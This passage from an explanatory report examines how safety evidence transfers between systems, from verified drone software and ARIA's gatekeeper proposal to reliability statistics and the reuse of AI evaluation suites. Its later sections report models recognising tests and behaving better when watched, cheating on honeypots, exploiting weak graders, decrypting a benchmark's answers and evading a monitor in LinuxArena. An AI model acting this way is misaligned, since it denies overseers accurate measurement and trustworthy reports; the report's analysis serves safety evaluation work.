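| The aircraft drops invalid messages | The method, and perhaps the communication code | The guarantee holds for the new design and messages |
| The aircraft acts on valid messages | The method | Messages reach the new aircraft's controls |
| The geofence software is correct | The proof, if the code is unchanged | Position data are accurate, and the aircraft can turn in time |

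The geofence in the last row is a monitor that overrides other software to keep an aircraft inside a set area. In the final phase, the team added the geofence and software that determines whether the helicopter is on the ground, and proved the helicopter versions of both correct. They also updated seL4 on the quadcopter with real-time extensions. After such a change, engineers can rerun an automated proof to find the steps that no longer work, which is usually easier than starting the proof again.

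HACMS is good evidence that verified components can move between quite different machines, but conditions were favourable. The programme had paired the two aircraft from the start and modified the source aircraft to match the target. Fisher recalls in *Formal Methods at Scale* that the final phase was also meant to show that the results were not particular to those two aircraft. Researchers studied other systems, including ground robots, military transport vehicles and satellites. Every study produced a report on which HACMS technologies could help, but only some tested them on part of the system, so the evidence beyond the helicopter is much weaker.

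### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* is a £59m research programme that set out to provide similar guarantees for AI. ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British public body that funds ambitious research. In the original plan, Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system operate only with a proof that it met a safety specification. The proof would refer to a mathematical model of the system's surroundings and establish a statement of this form:

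∀C ∈ I: P(unsafe outcome starting from C) ≤ p

The guarantee is that for every starting condition C in the set I, the probability of an unsafe outcome is at most p. The set I can be infinite, whereas an ordinary evaluation tries a finite list of questions. In one sample specification, the system must have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of harming someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. Such a guarantee relies on the assumptions that the model describes the real surroundings well enough and that the set I includes every starting condition that could arise.

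Dalrymple hoped that this workflow could become a "universal solution" for many applications, but he promised a demonstration only "in at least one narrow domain". Candidates included electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile networks. He planned to reuse the method and its tools across these domains, since a proof about an electricity grid does not apply to a clinical trial. Each domain needs its own mathematical model, which takes a lot of work to build. One ARIA-funded team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes.

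The programme changed course in late 2025, when it cancelled an £18m project to develop the machine-learning abilities that the gatekeeper would need. In an interview published by ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models were improving faster than he had expected and would probably soon have many of those abilities anyway. Ammann, the new programme director, adds in the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on using gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient.

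The £18m went towards tools for mathematical modelling and proof, and the first applications are now in cybersecurity. In the 2025 interview, Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between parts of critical infrastructure. Ammann cites HACMS to show that this kind of work is possible in principle. For now, the programme has turned towards conventional software, where contracts work best, but Ammann still wants to cover physical systems with learned components later.

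Ammann treats moving proofs between organisations as an unsolved problem. She writes that a proof is worth only as much as "the set of parties willing to act on it". A regulator who receives a company's safety case, or a team that builds on another team's component, needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in front of them. The company may also want to keep its design secret. Ammann mentions zero-knowledge proofs, which can convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the underlying information, but says adapting such techniques will take more work. The company would still have to disclose the proof's assumptions so that recipients could compare them with their own circumstances.

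Transferring proofs may matter less if AI can quickly produce a new one for each system. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still need to check. For example, even a flawless proof about Ariane 5's software would not have revealed the fault if it had assumed Ariane 4's trajectory.

### Why learned components fit contracts badly

SMIRK's pedestrian detector illustrates the difficulty. Ideally, its contract would guarantee that it reports every pedestrian in view. Proving this would require a mathematical definition of which pixel arrangements show a pedestrian, and with such a definition there would be little need to train a neural network. Developers can specify narrower properties, such as that a tiny change to an image must not change the detector's answer. But Dalrymple points out that such properties, which concern only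 a system's inputs and outputs, do not establish physical safety.

Developers usually have a measured error rate, which depends on the mix of inputs. A contract based on SMIRK's miss rate of 3.2 per cent for nearby pedestrians would have to assume that future images come from the same mix of scenes, which nobody can check from a single image. Suppose one in ten images at a new site is of a kind missing from the tests, and the detector performs as before on the rest. The old result then guarantees only that the miss rate is at most 0.9 × 3.2 + 0.1 × 100 ≈ 12.9 per cent, because the detector might miss every pedestrian in the unfamiliar images. The true rate could be much lower, but the old tests provide no evidence of that.

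Chaining contracts is also harder. Suppose a driverless car's steering software relies on the detector's measured error rate. Steering affects which scenes the camera sees, so new steering software can change the detector's error rate even if the detector and the roads stay the same.

One response is to prove something about the network and its surroundings together. Ammann proposes neural certificates, which build on a classical tool called a Lyapunov function. If a network controls an electricity grid, this function would assign a number to each state of the grid, much like a measure of energy. If the number keeps falling towards its minimum from every state in a region, the grid must settle down. Finding such a function by hand may be hopeless, but engineers can train a neural network to act as one, and checking the result is much easier than finding it. If they later replace the controller,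 they can check whether the old certificate still works before looking for a new one. The proof still depends on the equations that describe the grid, and the method is much better suited to voltages than to street scenes or conversations.

A more promising approach to transfer is to make the guarantee independent of the learned component. Ammann describes a system with a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller. The monitor watches for a dangerous situation and switches control to the backup in time to prevent it. If engineers can prove that the monitor, the backup and the switch between them keep the system safe whatever the main controller does, they can replace a learned main controller without redoing the proof. HACMS's geofence similarly overrides other software, whether a hacker or an ordinary error caused the trouble.

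This works only if the monitor can measure the danger and the system has a safe fallback. A geofence needs accurate position data and enough room to turn, so a faster aircraft would need a wider margin. For SMIRK, the danger is a pedestrian the detector has missed, and a monitor that could reliably spot that pedestrian could replace the detector. SMIRK's anomaly detector has a different purpose, and its false rejections add to the missed pedestrians. Chatbots are even harder to monitor because whether an answer is harmful depends on its meaning, so the monitor would probably have to be another learned model with the same problem.

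Verified isolation has a similar limit. On the quadcopter, seL4 stopped a compromised camera application from interfering with flight control, but it could not have made the application's output correct. The aircraft could fly without the camera, whereas SMIRK cannot brake for pedestrians without its detector. Isolating a faulty detector would therefore protect the car's other software but leave pedestrians at risk.

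Engineers can also monitor assumptions during operation. Ammann wants software to check whether observations still match the mathematical model of the system's surroundings. That would help with assumptions that held at installation but failed later, though the system would still need a safe way to respond. Ariane 5's software detected its own error but responded by shutting down, which led to the loss of the rocket.

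## What one system's test record says about another

Few learned components come with a proof, so the evidence for them is mostly test results. The simplest case is a system that handled all n test inputs correctly. This record cannot show that the system never fails, but it makes a high failure rate unlikely.

### From passed tests to a failure rate

Suppose the system fails on a fraction x of the inputs it receives in use, and testers draw inputs at random from the same mix. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1−x)^n. A system that fails once in 100 inputs has almost no chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row, while one that fails once in 10,000 has a 74 per cent chance.

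Turning this into a probability for x requires a prior, which describes how likely each failure rate seemed before testing. A uniform prior treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n passes, Bayes' theorem gives the rate a probability density of (n+1)(1−x)^n. Integrating this from p to 1 gives the probability that the rate exceeds p:

P(x > p) = (1−p)^(n+1)

For n = 3,000 and p = 1/1,000, this is 0.999^3,001, or about 0.05. The tester can therefore be about 95 per cent sure that the system fails less than once in 1,000 inputs. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, gives an equivalent rule of thumb. To show that a system fails less than once in N demands, testers need about 3N passes for 95 per cent confidence and 4.6N for 99 per cent. Showing that a system fails less than once in 100 million demands therefore takes about 300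 million passes at 95 per cent confidence.

The uniform prior is pessimistic. Before any tests, it assigns a 99.9 per cent probability to the system having a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 inputs. Someone with good reason to expect a lower rate could choose another prior and need fewer tests, but would have to defend the choice.

### The floor set by doubt about similarity

Suppose a source system achieved the 3,000 passes, and its developer wants to rely on them for a target system that does the same job on the same mix of inputs. The developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the target is worse than the source. If the target fails more than once in 1,000 inputs, then either the source does too or the target is worse. The probability that the target fails that often is therefore at most about 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15.

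| Failure-free tests of the source | Probability that the source exceeds 1 in 1,000 | Upper bound on that probability for the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 5,000 | 0.007 | 0.107 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.10005 |

No amount of testing the source can bring the bound below 0.10. The true probability may be lower, since a target slightly worse than an excellent source could still meet the limit. But the source's tests cannot show whether the target is slightly or much worse. Only evidence about the target itself, or about how the two systems compare, can lower the bound further.

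Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021), in *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, suggest basing the doubt about the comparison on how often similar changes have made systems less reliable. If 2 in 100 comparable bug fixes had reduced reliability, the developer could set the doubt at 0.02 instead of 0.10, and the bound after 3,000 source tests would fall to 0.07.

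The design can also provide evidence. If engineers add an independent monitor that can trigger the safety action on its own, the new system should fail dangerously only where the old one did. For SMIRK, a monitor that could only add braking would not increase the number of pedestrians the car fails to brake for, although it might increase ghost braking. Some doubt would remain, because a fault in the monitor could affect the rest of the system.

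### Reasoning from the worst case

Engineers seldom have enough evidence to justify a complete prior for one system, let alone for two related ones. With conservative Bayesian inference, they specify only the beliefs they can defend, and the method calculates the least favourable result across all priors that fit those beliefs.

Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, apply this method to a new system that replaces an old one. In one example, the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the old system fails on at most one in 1,000 demands (occasions when the system has to act), and 90 per cent sure that the new one is no worse. Without tests of the new system, its worst-case expected failure rate is 11 per cent, because it might fail every time if it is worse than the old one. Ten passed tests reduce this rate to 0.5 per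 cent, and 1,000 reduce it to just over 0.1 per cent.

After that, more passes hardly help, and the figure never drops below 0.1 per cent. The assessor has not expressed any belief that the old system fails less often than one time in 1,000, so in the worst case both systems fail at exactly that rate. If the assessor can also justify a 50 per cent probability that the old system has no faults, 10,000 passes bring the worst-case figure down to about one in 27,000. Such a belief may be reasonable for simple protection software, but it cannot be justified for a component like SMIRK's detector, which has a known error rate.

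Littlewood and colleagues also warn that an assessor who is certain the new system is no worse than the old one will be too optimistic if they use the old system's probability distribution as the prior for the new one. This looks cautious, but it ignores uncertainty about how much better the new system is. Where the old system might have been terrible, the new one might be mediocre, and a mediocre system takes more tests to expose. In one of their examples, the old system's expected failure rate is about one in 1,000 and the new system passes 100,000 tests. Reusing the old distribution gives an expected failure rate of about one in 112,000 for the new system, but the worst case consistent with the same beliefs is one in 38,000.

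These calculations need a number for confidence in the new system, and in 2020 Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case where anyone had stated one. Engineers could still try several values to see how much their conclusion depends on which number they choose.

### When a better source record lowers confidence in the target

The 10 per cent doubt in the earlier calculation stayed the same as the source passed more tests. Whether that is reasonable depends on where the doubt comes from.

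Salako and colleagues consider a self-driving car that has covered many miles in one city without a fatality and is about to move to another. The company wants 95 per cent confidence that the fatality rate in the new city will be at most one per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for human drivers in the United States. More safe miles in the old city at first reduce the number of safe miles needed in the new one, but beyond a certain point they increase that number without limit.

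This can happen when confidence in the target rests only on a general expectation. Suppose a better development process produces the safer system in 90 per cent of comparisons with an older process. If one old system then survives billions of miles, it is probably among the best the older process produced, and a typical new system may well be worse. In the least favourable case, the source is almost perfect and the target just misses the required rate.

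Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, avoid the problem with a stronger condition, "unconditional improvement". The developer must have the same confidence φ that the target is no worse, however good the source really is. A repair to a known weakness might justify this, whereas a general expectation about two development processes would not. As failure-free tests of the source increase without limit, the lowest possible confidence that the target's failure rate is at most p approaches

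φ(1−ε)^m / [φ(1−ε)^m + (1−φ)(1−p)^m]

Here m is the number of failure-free tests of the target, and ε is a stricter rate that the developers are somewhat confident both systems meet. With m = 0, the formula reduces to φ, so a 10 per cent doubt again limits confidence to 90 per cent. If φ is 0.9, p is one in 1,000 and ε is one in 10,000, about 830 passes by the target raise confidence to 95 per cent. Without the source's record, a developer starting from a uniform prior would need about 3,000 passes to reach the same confidence. The source's record can therefore save a lot of testing, provided the developer can justify the beliefs behind φ and ε.

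### When the mix of inputs changes

A failure rate also depends on the operational profile, which is how often each kind of input occurs in use. Suppose a system fails on 5 per cent of hard inputs and never on easy ones. If 1 per cent of inputs are hard, it fails on 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 per cent of all inputs. At a site where 20 per cent are hard, the same system fails on 0.20 × 5 = 1 per cent, or 20 times as often.

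The original tests could easily miss this. When 1 per cent of inputs are hard, the system has a 22 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests in a row. Its developer would then correctly conclude that it fails less than once in 1,000 inputs at the first site, but it would fail ten times in 1,000 at the second.

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, show how to adjust a perfect test record for a new profile. Engineers sort the inputs into classes and find the class whose share grows by the largest factor. They then divide the number of tests by that factor to get the number that still count. In the example above, the share of hard inputs grows by a factor of 20, so the 3,000 tests count as only 150. By the rule of thumb, they support a limit of about 2 per cent instead of 0.1 per cent.

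A test record transfers least well when inputs that were rare in testing become more common in use. In one of Bishop and Povyakalo's examples, a system passes 3,000 tests spread over five classes of input, but only six come from the rarest class. If that class grows from 0.2 to 10.2 per cent of use, the 95 per cent limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1 to 4.0 per cent. With another 300 passes in that class, the limit after the same change would be 0.22 per cent. With 300 more in every class, the original limit would hold even if any class grew by up to ten percentage points. Testers who expect a system to move to a new setting can therefore prepare by testing rare inputs more heavily than current use requires.

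The adjustment works only if engineers can list the classes and estimate their new shares, and if the failure rate within each class stays the same. For a nuclear protection system, the classes are types of plant incident. A chatbot's classes are much harder to list.

Sometimes engineers can argue instead that the new conditions are no harsher than the old. Littlewood and colleagues note that their results for replacing a system also apply to moving a system to a new environment, with a belief about the new environment taking the place of the belief about the new system. They cite Ariane 5 as a case where that belief was wrong.

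### "Proven in use" arguments

Safety standards allow some developers to use a record of past operation as evidence, in a "proven in use" argument. According to Salako and colleagues, IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, requires the record to come from an identical system under identical conditions of use. The car industry's guidance on ISO 26262 (ISO, 2012) includes an example with a definition of the candidate for reuse, an analysis of what has changed and target values.

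Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, report that many developers want to "put in the numbers" from their operating history and read off a result. They argue that this usually fails because the history doesn't meet the conditions behind the formula:

- Future inputs must have the same distribution as past ones.
- The outcome of each trial must not depend on earlier trials.
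- Somebody must have detected every failure.
- No unnoticed feature of the surroundings may have affected the results.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist on "identical" inputs because of cases like software with a hidden maintenance mode, in which it stops performing its safety function. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on. A long operating history may not include that combination, so a new user whose inputs occasionally do would see failures that the history gave no reason to expect. Software can also depend unexpectedly on its surroundings. One developer assured assessors that its software did not depend on GPS signals, but when the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

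In another of their examples, a client has records of 100 million failure-free hours for an operating system and wants to show that it fails less than once in 10 million hours. If each hour were an independent trial, 30 million hours would be enough for 95 per cent confidence. But an operating system carries information from one hour to the next. A more natural trial is a whole run from start-up to shutdown. There are far fewer of those, and each has a long sequence of inputs that will probably never recur. Ladkin and Littlewood cannot see how anyone could show that future runs would follow the same distribution.

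Salako and colleagues consider the "identical" rule too strict. They argue that small changes seldom ruin a system's reliability, so a record from a slightly different system is still relevant. They would rather include doubt about the effect of the difference explicitly in the calculation. This works well when engineers know what changed and have seen the effects of similar changes. It doesn't help much with the maintenance mode, because someone who has never heard of the mode has no basis for estimating the doubt. The strict rule is safer in that case, although it also discards a lot of useful evidence.

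### Whether the assumptions hold for AI

A developer might build 3,000 tests for a language model by writing 100 variants of each of 30 scenarios. If the model always handles the variants of a scenario alike, there are only 30 independent trials. Even if it passed them all, there would be a 97 per cent probability, under the uniform prior, that it fails on more than one in 1,000 inputs. SMIRK's verification images raise a similar problem because they share three pedestrian figures. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the conservative approach to such tests. Randomness in a model's answers is less of a problem, because a model that sometimes answers the same question differently can still have a stable failure rate.

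Failures are also harder to detect, because people may disagree about whether an answer was harmful, whereas it is easy to tell whether a protection system shut down a reactor. If a grader catches a random 80 per cent of failures, 3,000 apparent passes still support a limit of one failure in 800, instead of one in 1,000. But the record sets no limit on how often a kind of failure happens if the grader never recognises it.

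Developers can allow for some uncertainty in their records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a method for when they don't know which kinds of failure occurred. If there were two failures and two possible kinds, the assessor calculates the confidence for each possible split between the kinds and uses the lowest. The method still requires somebody to have noticed both failures.

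The formula also assumes a fixed system, but developers frequently update AI models. If each of five updates has a 10 per cent chance of making the model worse, the earlier bound of 0.15 for one change grows to 0.05 + 5 × 0.10 = 0.55. Testing the latest version directly would avoid this accumulation. Confidence in an update is also harder to justify if the update was not meant to improve safety. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note that a change to a self-driving car may improve its performance without making it safer. A newly trained language model differs from its predecessor in many ways, so the case for unconditional improvement is much weaker than for a repair to one known fault.

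The way people use a model can change even if the model doesn't. Once someone discovers a prompt that defeats a chatbot's safeguards, others can copy it, and an input that was one in a million during testing can become common within days. A low failure rate on ordinary inputs is therefore weak evidence of how the model will perform against people who are looking for failures.

Finally, the model must behave in tests as it does in real use. A protection system cannot distinguish a realistic simulated emergency from a real one, but a language model may recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. If this changes its behaviour, tests and real use are separate classes of input in Bishop and Povyakalo's sense, and the developer has no tests from the real-use class. More tests would help only if the model took them for real use.

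## Running the same evaluations on a different model

An evaluation suite is a fixed set of tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Developers run the same suite on each new model because good tests are expensive to build and reusing them lets developers compare scores. The comparison is valid only if the tests measure the same thing in both models. Evaluation awareness and several more ordinary changes can break that condition.

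### What a test measures

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is said to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks, which are published tests with a standard method of scoring. Only 16 per cent of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models, and 27 per cent relied on convenience samples (tasks that were easy to collect). The review gives the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from an exam taken without calculators. Examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic in such exams simple, so the benchmark gives little idea of how well a model would calculate with awkward numbers.

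In the cyber template, construct validity is the side-claim that the proxy tasks represent real attacks. A developer who reuses the suite tends to reuse that claim too, but it can fail for the new model even if it held for the old one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 includes a test of whether a model can design DNA fragments that evade gene-synthesis companies' screening. The automatic grader may reject some approaches that would work and pass some designs that would not. A weak model fails the test anyway, so these mistakes hardly matter, but they may decide the ranking once models can produce plausible designs. Anthropic increasingly doubts that the scores indicate whether the designs would work, and plans to retire the test.

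### Saturation

A suite is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that a better one can hardly score higher. A common statistical model of testing relates a model's chance of success p to its ability a and the task's difficulty d:

log(p / (1−p)) = a − d

Under this formula, an improvement that raises a model's score from 50 to 73 per cent on one set of tasks raises it only from 95 to 98 per cent on an easier set. With 100 tasks in each set, the first gain is about 3.5 times its standard error, the usual measure of random variation, and is easy to detect. The second is about 1.2 times its standard error, so the improved model is hard to distinguish from the original.

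According to Epoch AI, a research organisation, the version of Claude Mythos Preview that Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026 was much better at developing exploits than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Some early comparisons had rated the two models roughly level at cyberattacks, partly because both scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks. Other comparisons had used an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which really was close to GPT-5.5. A safety case therefore has to identify the exact version behind each score, because two versions with the same name can differ as much as two separate models.

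Saturation is especially harmful to an inability argument, which needs an upper limit on what the model can do. In June, METR (2026), an independent evaluator, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find such a limit quickly, but could not find one. The model occasionally misread nuanced instructions and made poor choices on a more open-ended research task, but METR said it would need more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. It still judged, based on the tests, background trends and information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

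Harder tasks restore some of the lost information. METR measures progress with a "time horizon", the time a skilled human would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. If that pace continues, the horizon will quadruple in about seven months, and models will then succeed half the time on tasks of that length, which are very hard for them now. A task suite can therefore go out of date between one safety case and the next.

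The new tasks also include work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks that a computer can grade are the easiest to put in a suite, and models improve fastest on them. A nearly perfect score on an old suite may therefore overstate how much of a researcher's job a model can do, even though it is a poor measure of the limit of the model's abilities.

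Developers often respond to saturation by relying on other evidence. Anthropic did not run its automated tests of AI research on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had beaten the best human scores on many of them. It relied mainly on its staff's experience of working with the model, which suggested that Mythos 5.1 was not close to replacing them. It also used CoBench, an internal test in which a model diagnoses problems that Anthropic's engineers once solved. Mythos 5.1 scored below 85 per cent, the minimum Anthropic would expect from a model able to replace its research staff.

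Outside reviewers have had to change their methods too. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and added a few tests of its own. METR (2026) called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on verifiable tasks, based mainly on one benchmark and on what Anthropic had told it. These sources can be informative, but a review that relies on them is less independent than one based on a suite that the reviewer runs and grades.

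Surveying a model's users is a doubtful substitute for running the evaluations on it. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. The argument relied partly on a survey of staff who used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of later evidence, including its own evaluations.

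Saturation can make published scores bunch together and their uncertainty extend mostly upwards. Anthropic's index, which combines many benchmarks, puts Mythos 5.1 at 162.0 (95 per cent interval 158.2 to 169.0) and Mythos 5 at 159.5 (156.3 to 165.5). The intervals largely overlap, and each extends about twice as far above the estimate as below it. This may be because few of the remaining benchmarks are hard enough to set an upper limit on the estimate.

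A developer may also discount a high score. In a test of automated influence campaigns, a variant of Mythos 5.1 without the usual training to refuse harmful requests scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher risk tier. The company called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and its targets were simulated people. Both criticisms are reasonable, but a threshold offers little protection if the developer responds to a model reaching it by doubting the test.

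### Weaker elicitation

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. They usually tune prompts, time limits and tools on the models they already have, so a new model may score low because the old settings don't suit it. Underestimating ability is the dangerous error in an inability argument, because the low score looks like evidence of safety.

A result that contradicts everyday experience is one warning sign. On CoBench, Mythos 5.1 scored slightly below Opus 5, another Anthropic model, although Anthropic's staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for that kind of work. Anthropic suggests that Mythos 5.1 tended to run shorter investigations within the same budget. ExploitBench, a test of developing software exploits, addresses a similar problem by adding a second condition, in which the testing software prompts the model to keep trying if it stops with budget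 left and has not fully succeeded.

Refusals also lower scores. Mythos 5.1 tended to refuse some biology tasks, so Anthropic took several scores from an earlier "helpful-only" version without the training that makes the model refuse. Its expert testers generally used that version too. The earlier version still refused occasionally, and Anthropic suspects it was worse than the final model at some scientific reasoning. The biology assessment therefore relies partly on applying one version's results to another. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final model and judged the results relevant, but said the difference between the versions modestly reduced its confidence.

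The number of attempts also matters. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 eight attempts at predicting the properties of RNA sequences. Its average performance was above the 90th percentile of 57 human participants, and one attempt beat all 57. Average performance is the fairer comparison between models, but someone who can recognise a good answer needs only the best attempt.

Problems with a model's tools can be mistaken for limits of the model itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams of scientists used Mythos 5.2. The teams reported significant operational difficulties, which Anthropic attributed to particular product surfaces and tool use, and not necessarily to the model's capability. A later team with better software could get better results from the same model, and a safety case that had treated the first result as the limit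 of Mythos 5.2's capability would then be wrong.

### Contamination

A test is contaminated if the model has seen its answers before or can find them during the test. If the answers to 20 of 100 questions have leaked, a model that could solve half of those 20 and half of the other 80 unaided would score 60 per cent instead of 50. The older a published suite is, the more time its answers have had to spread, so a new model may gain more from leaks than the model for which the suite was written. Mythos 5.1's training data run to June 2026, so it could have seen all but a very few established public tests.

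A model that searches the web can come across leaked test answers even if it wasn't trained on them. BrowseComp tests whether a model can find obscure information online, and its answers have appeared in academic papers, blog posts and code repositories. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (Anthropic, 2026) also reports cases where the model recognised the test and decrypted its answers. When this happens, the score partly measures the ability to find an answer key, which can show up in the transcripts but not in the total score.

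Training on tasks similar to the test is harder to detect than training on the test itself, because there are no leaked answers to find. METR found Mythos 5.1 particularly impressive on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained contest in speeding up the training of a small language model, but added that Anthropic might have optimised the model's training for tasks of that kind. The skill could be real and still be weak evidence of research ability in general. A useful check is to write new questions of equal difficulty and see whether the score falls. Evaluators can also keep the test private, as Anthropic's partner Dyno Therapeutics does with its biological sequences.

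For an inability argument, contamination is usually a conservative error, because it makes the model look more able than it is. In tests of behaviour, however, contamination can make a model seem safer than it is, because a model trained on published descriptions of a safety test may have learned what a good answer looks like.

### Changed tools around the model

A score depends on both the model and the software around it. The next table lists cases where changing that software or its settings changed the result for the same weights. The Terminal-Bench figures come from *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about Anthropic's own comparison, and the rest come from Anthropic.

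| Test | What changed | Effect on the result |
|---|---|---|
| Virology questions with images | The program that runs the test | Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55, and Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59 |
| Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks | Stricter safeguards around the 5.1 model | The score fell by 5.1 points |
| LinuxArena, a test of completing a side task without a monitor noticing | Extended reasoning switched on for Mythos 5.1 | Success fell from 22 to 13.9 per cent |

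The new virology program reversed the ranking of two models. Anthropic does not consider such small differences meaningful, and both models still score far above the experts' average of 0.22, so Anthropic's conclusion about risk still holds. But a claim that one model is no more capable than the other would be unreliable, because whether it was true would depend on which program the developer used.

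The Terminal-Bench result compares two products with identical weights. Vetted customers can use Mythos 5.1, while the public gets Fable 5.1, which has stricter safeguards for biology and cyberattacks. On most interfaces, Fable 5.1 passes flagged requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that this happened so consistently on its cyber tests that Fable 5.1 performed almost the same as Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1's cyber score therefore largely measures the older model. paddo reports that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests worked on the fallback model. A developer who tested only the new weights would miss that weakness in the product.

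The monitor is part of the LinuxArena test. Mythos 5.1 did 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as Mythos Preview, but Anthropic had since replaced the monitor with a stronger one. Mythos Preview had evaded the older monitor 15 per cent of the time, close to the newer model's results against the newer monitor. Anthropic infers that its oversight is about as effective as before. That is sensible for these two combinations of model and monitor, but it would not apply to a company that used Mythos 5.1 with the old monitor.

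### Evaluation awareness

Anthropic measures evaluation awareness in its automated audit, which puts a model through many simulated situations. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the model's awareness of being tested appears to have shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

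These figures come from the Mythos 5.2 system card, as reported by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. cheema objects that the card's wording leaves it unclear how common awareness is, and that the card gives little or no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour. The second objection is more serious, because a high score means that awareness influenced a choice but doesn't show whether the model behaved better, behaved worse or simply remarked on the test.

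A simple calculation shows how much the missing estimate matters. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction r of cases when it does not suspect a test. Suppose also that awareness of being tested shapes its choice in a fraction a of transcripts, and that it never misbehaves in those. The audit's measured rate of misbehaviour is then (1−a)r. If r is 3 per cent for both models, the measured rate is 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 and 1.7 per cent for Mythos 5.2, so the newer model looks safer although it behaves no better in real use. The distortion would be smaller if awareness only sometimes improved behaviour, and larger if models mostly recognised the tests in which they would otherwise have misbehaved.

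In a test reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026), a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. This is much higher than Anthropic's 43 per cent, but the figures are compatible because the two organisations used different tests, and considering a possibility is a weaker condition than acting on it. The institute's result still leaves very few cases in which it could observe the model without that suspicion.

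*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment with a honeypot, a task designed to tempt a model into cheating. When a line was added to the prompt saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour, Fable 5.1's cheating rate fell only slightly, from 57 to 53 per cent. The rate for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released about two months later, fell from 34 to 7 per cent.

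On a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs and Opus 5.5 in about 30 per cent, but much of this apparent gain in honesty may come from recognising honeypots. Fable 5.2 did cheat on an ordinary programming task with an exploitable flaw, and peralice suspects that it exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5 does. The work took only a couple of days, and its author calls it very tentative. The added line may also have worked as a hint about what the user wanted. A proper study would vary the wording and use many kinds of task, but the design takes little enough effort for developers to include it whenever they reuse a behavioural suite.

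Counting a model's remarks about being tested is a poor alternative. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Mythos Preview, reports that the model made about 30 per cent more such remarks than Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the increase more to extra refusals, and new ways of phrasing them, than to any large change in how the model reasoned about tests.

Removing awareness through training is difficult too. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes training a model to avoid scheming after filtering out every example that showed awareness. Awareness still rose, even though the training run was small. The speaker expects the same result for any developer that trains modern models by reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards. One small run cannot establish that, but it suggests that developers should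 measure awareness afresh in each model.

### Auditing methods and planted behaviours

Auditors also look for hidden tendencies that ordinary tests might miss. To test an auditing method, researchers plant a known behaviour in a model and ask auditors who have not been told about it to find it. This model is a demonstrator for the method's target, a model whose faults nobody planted.

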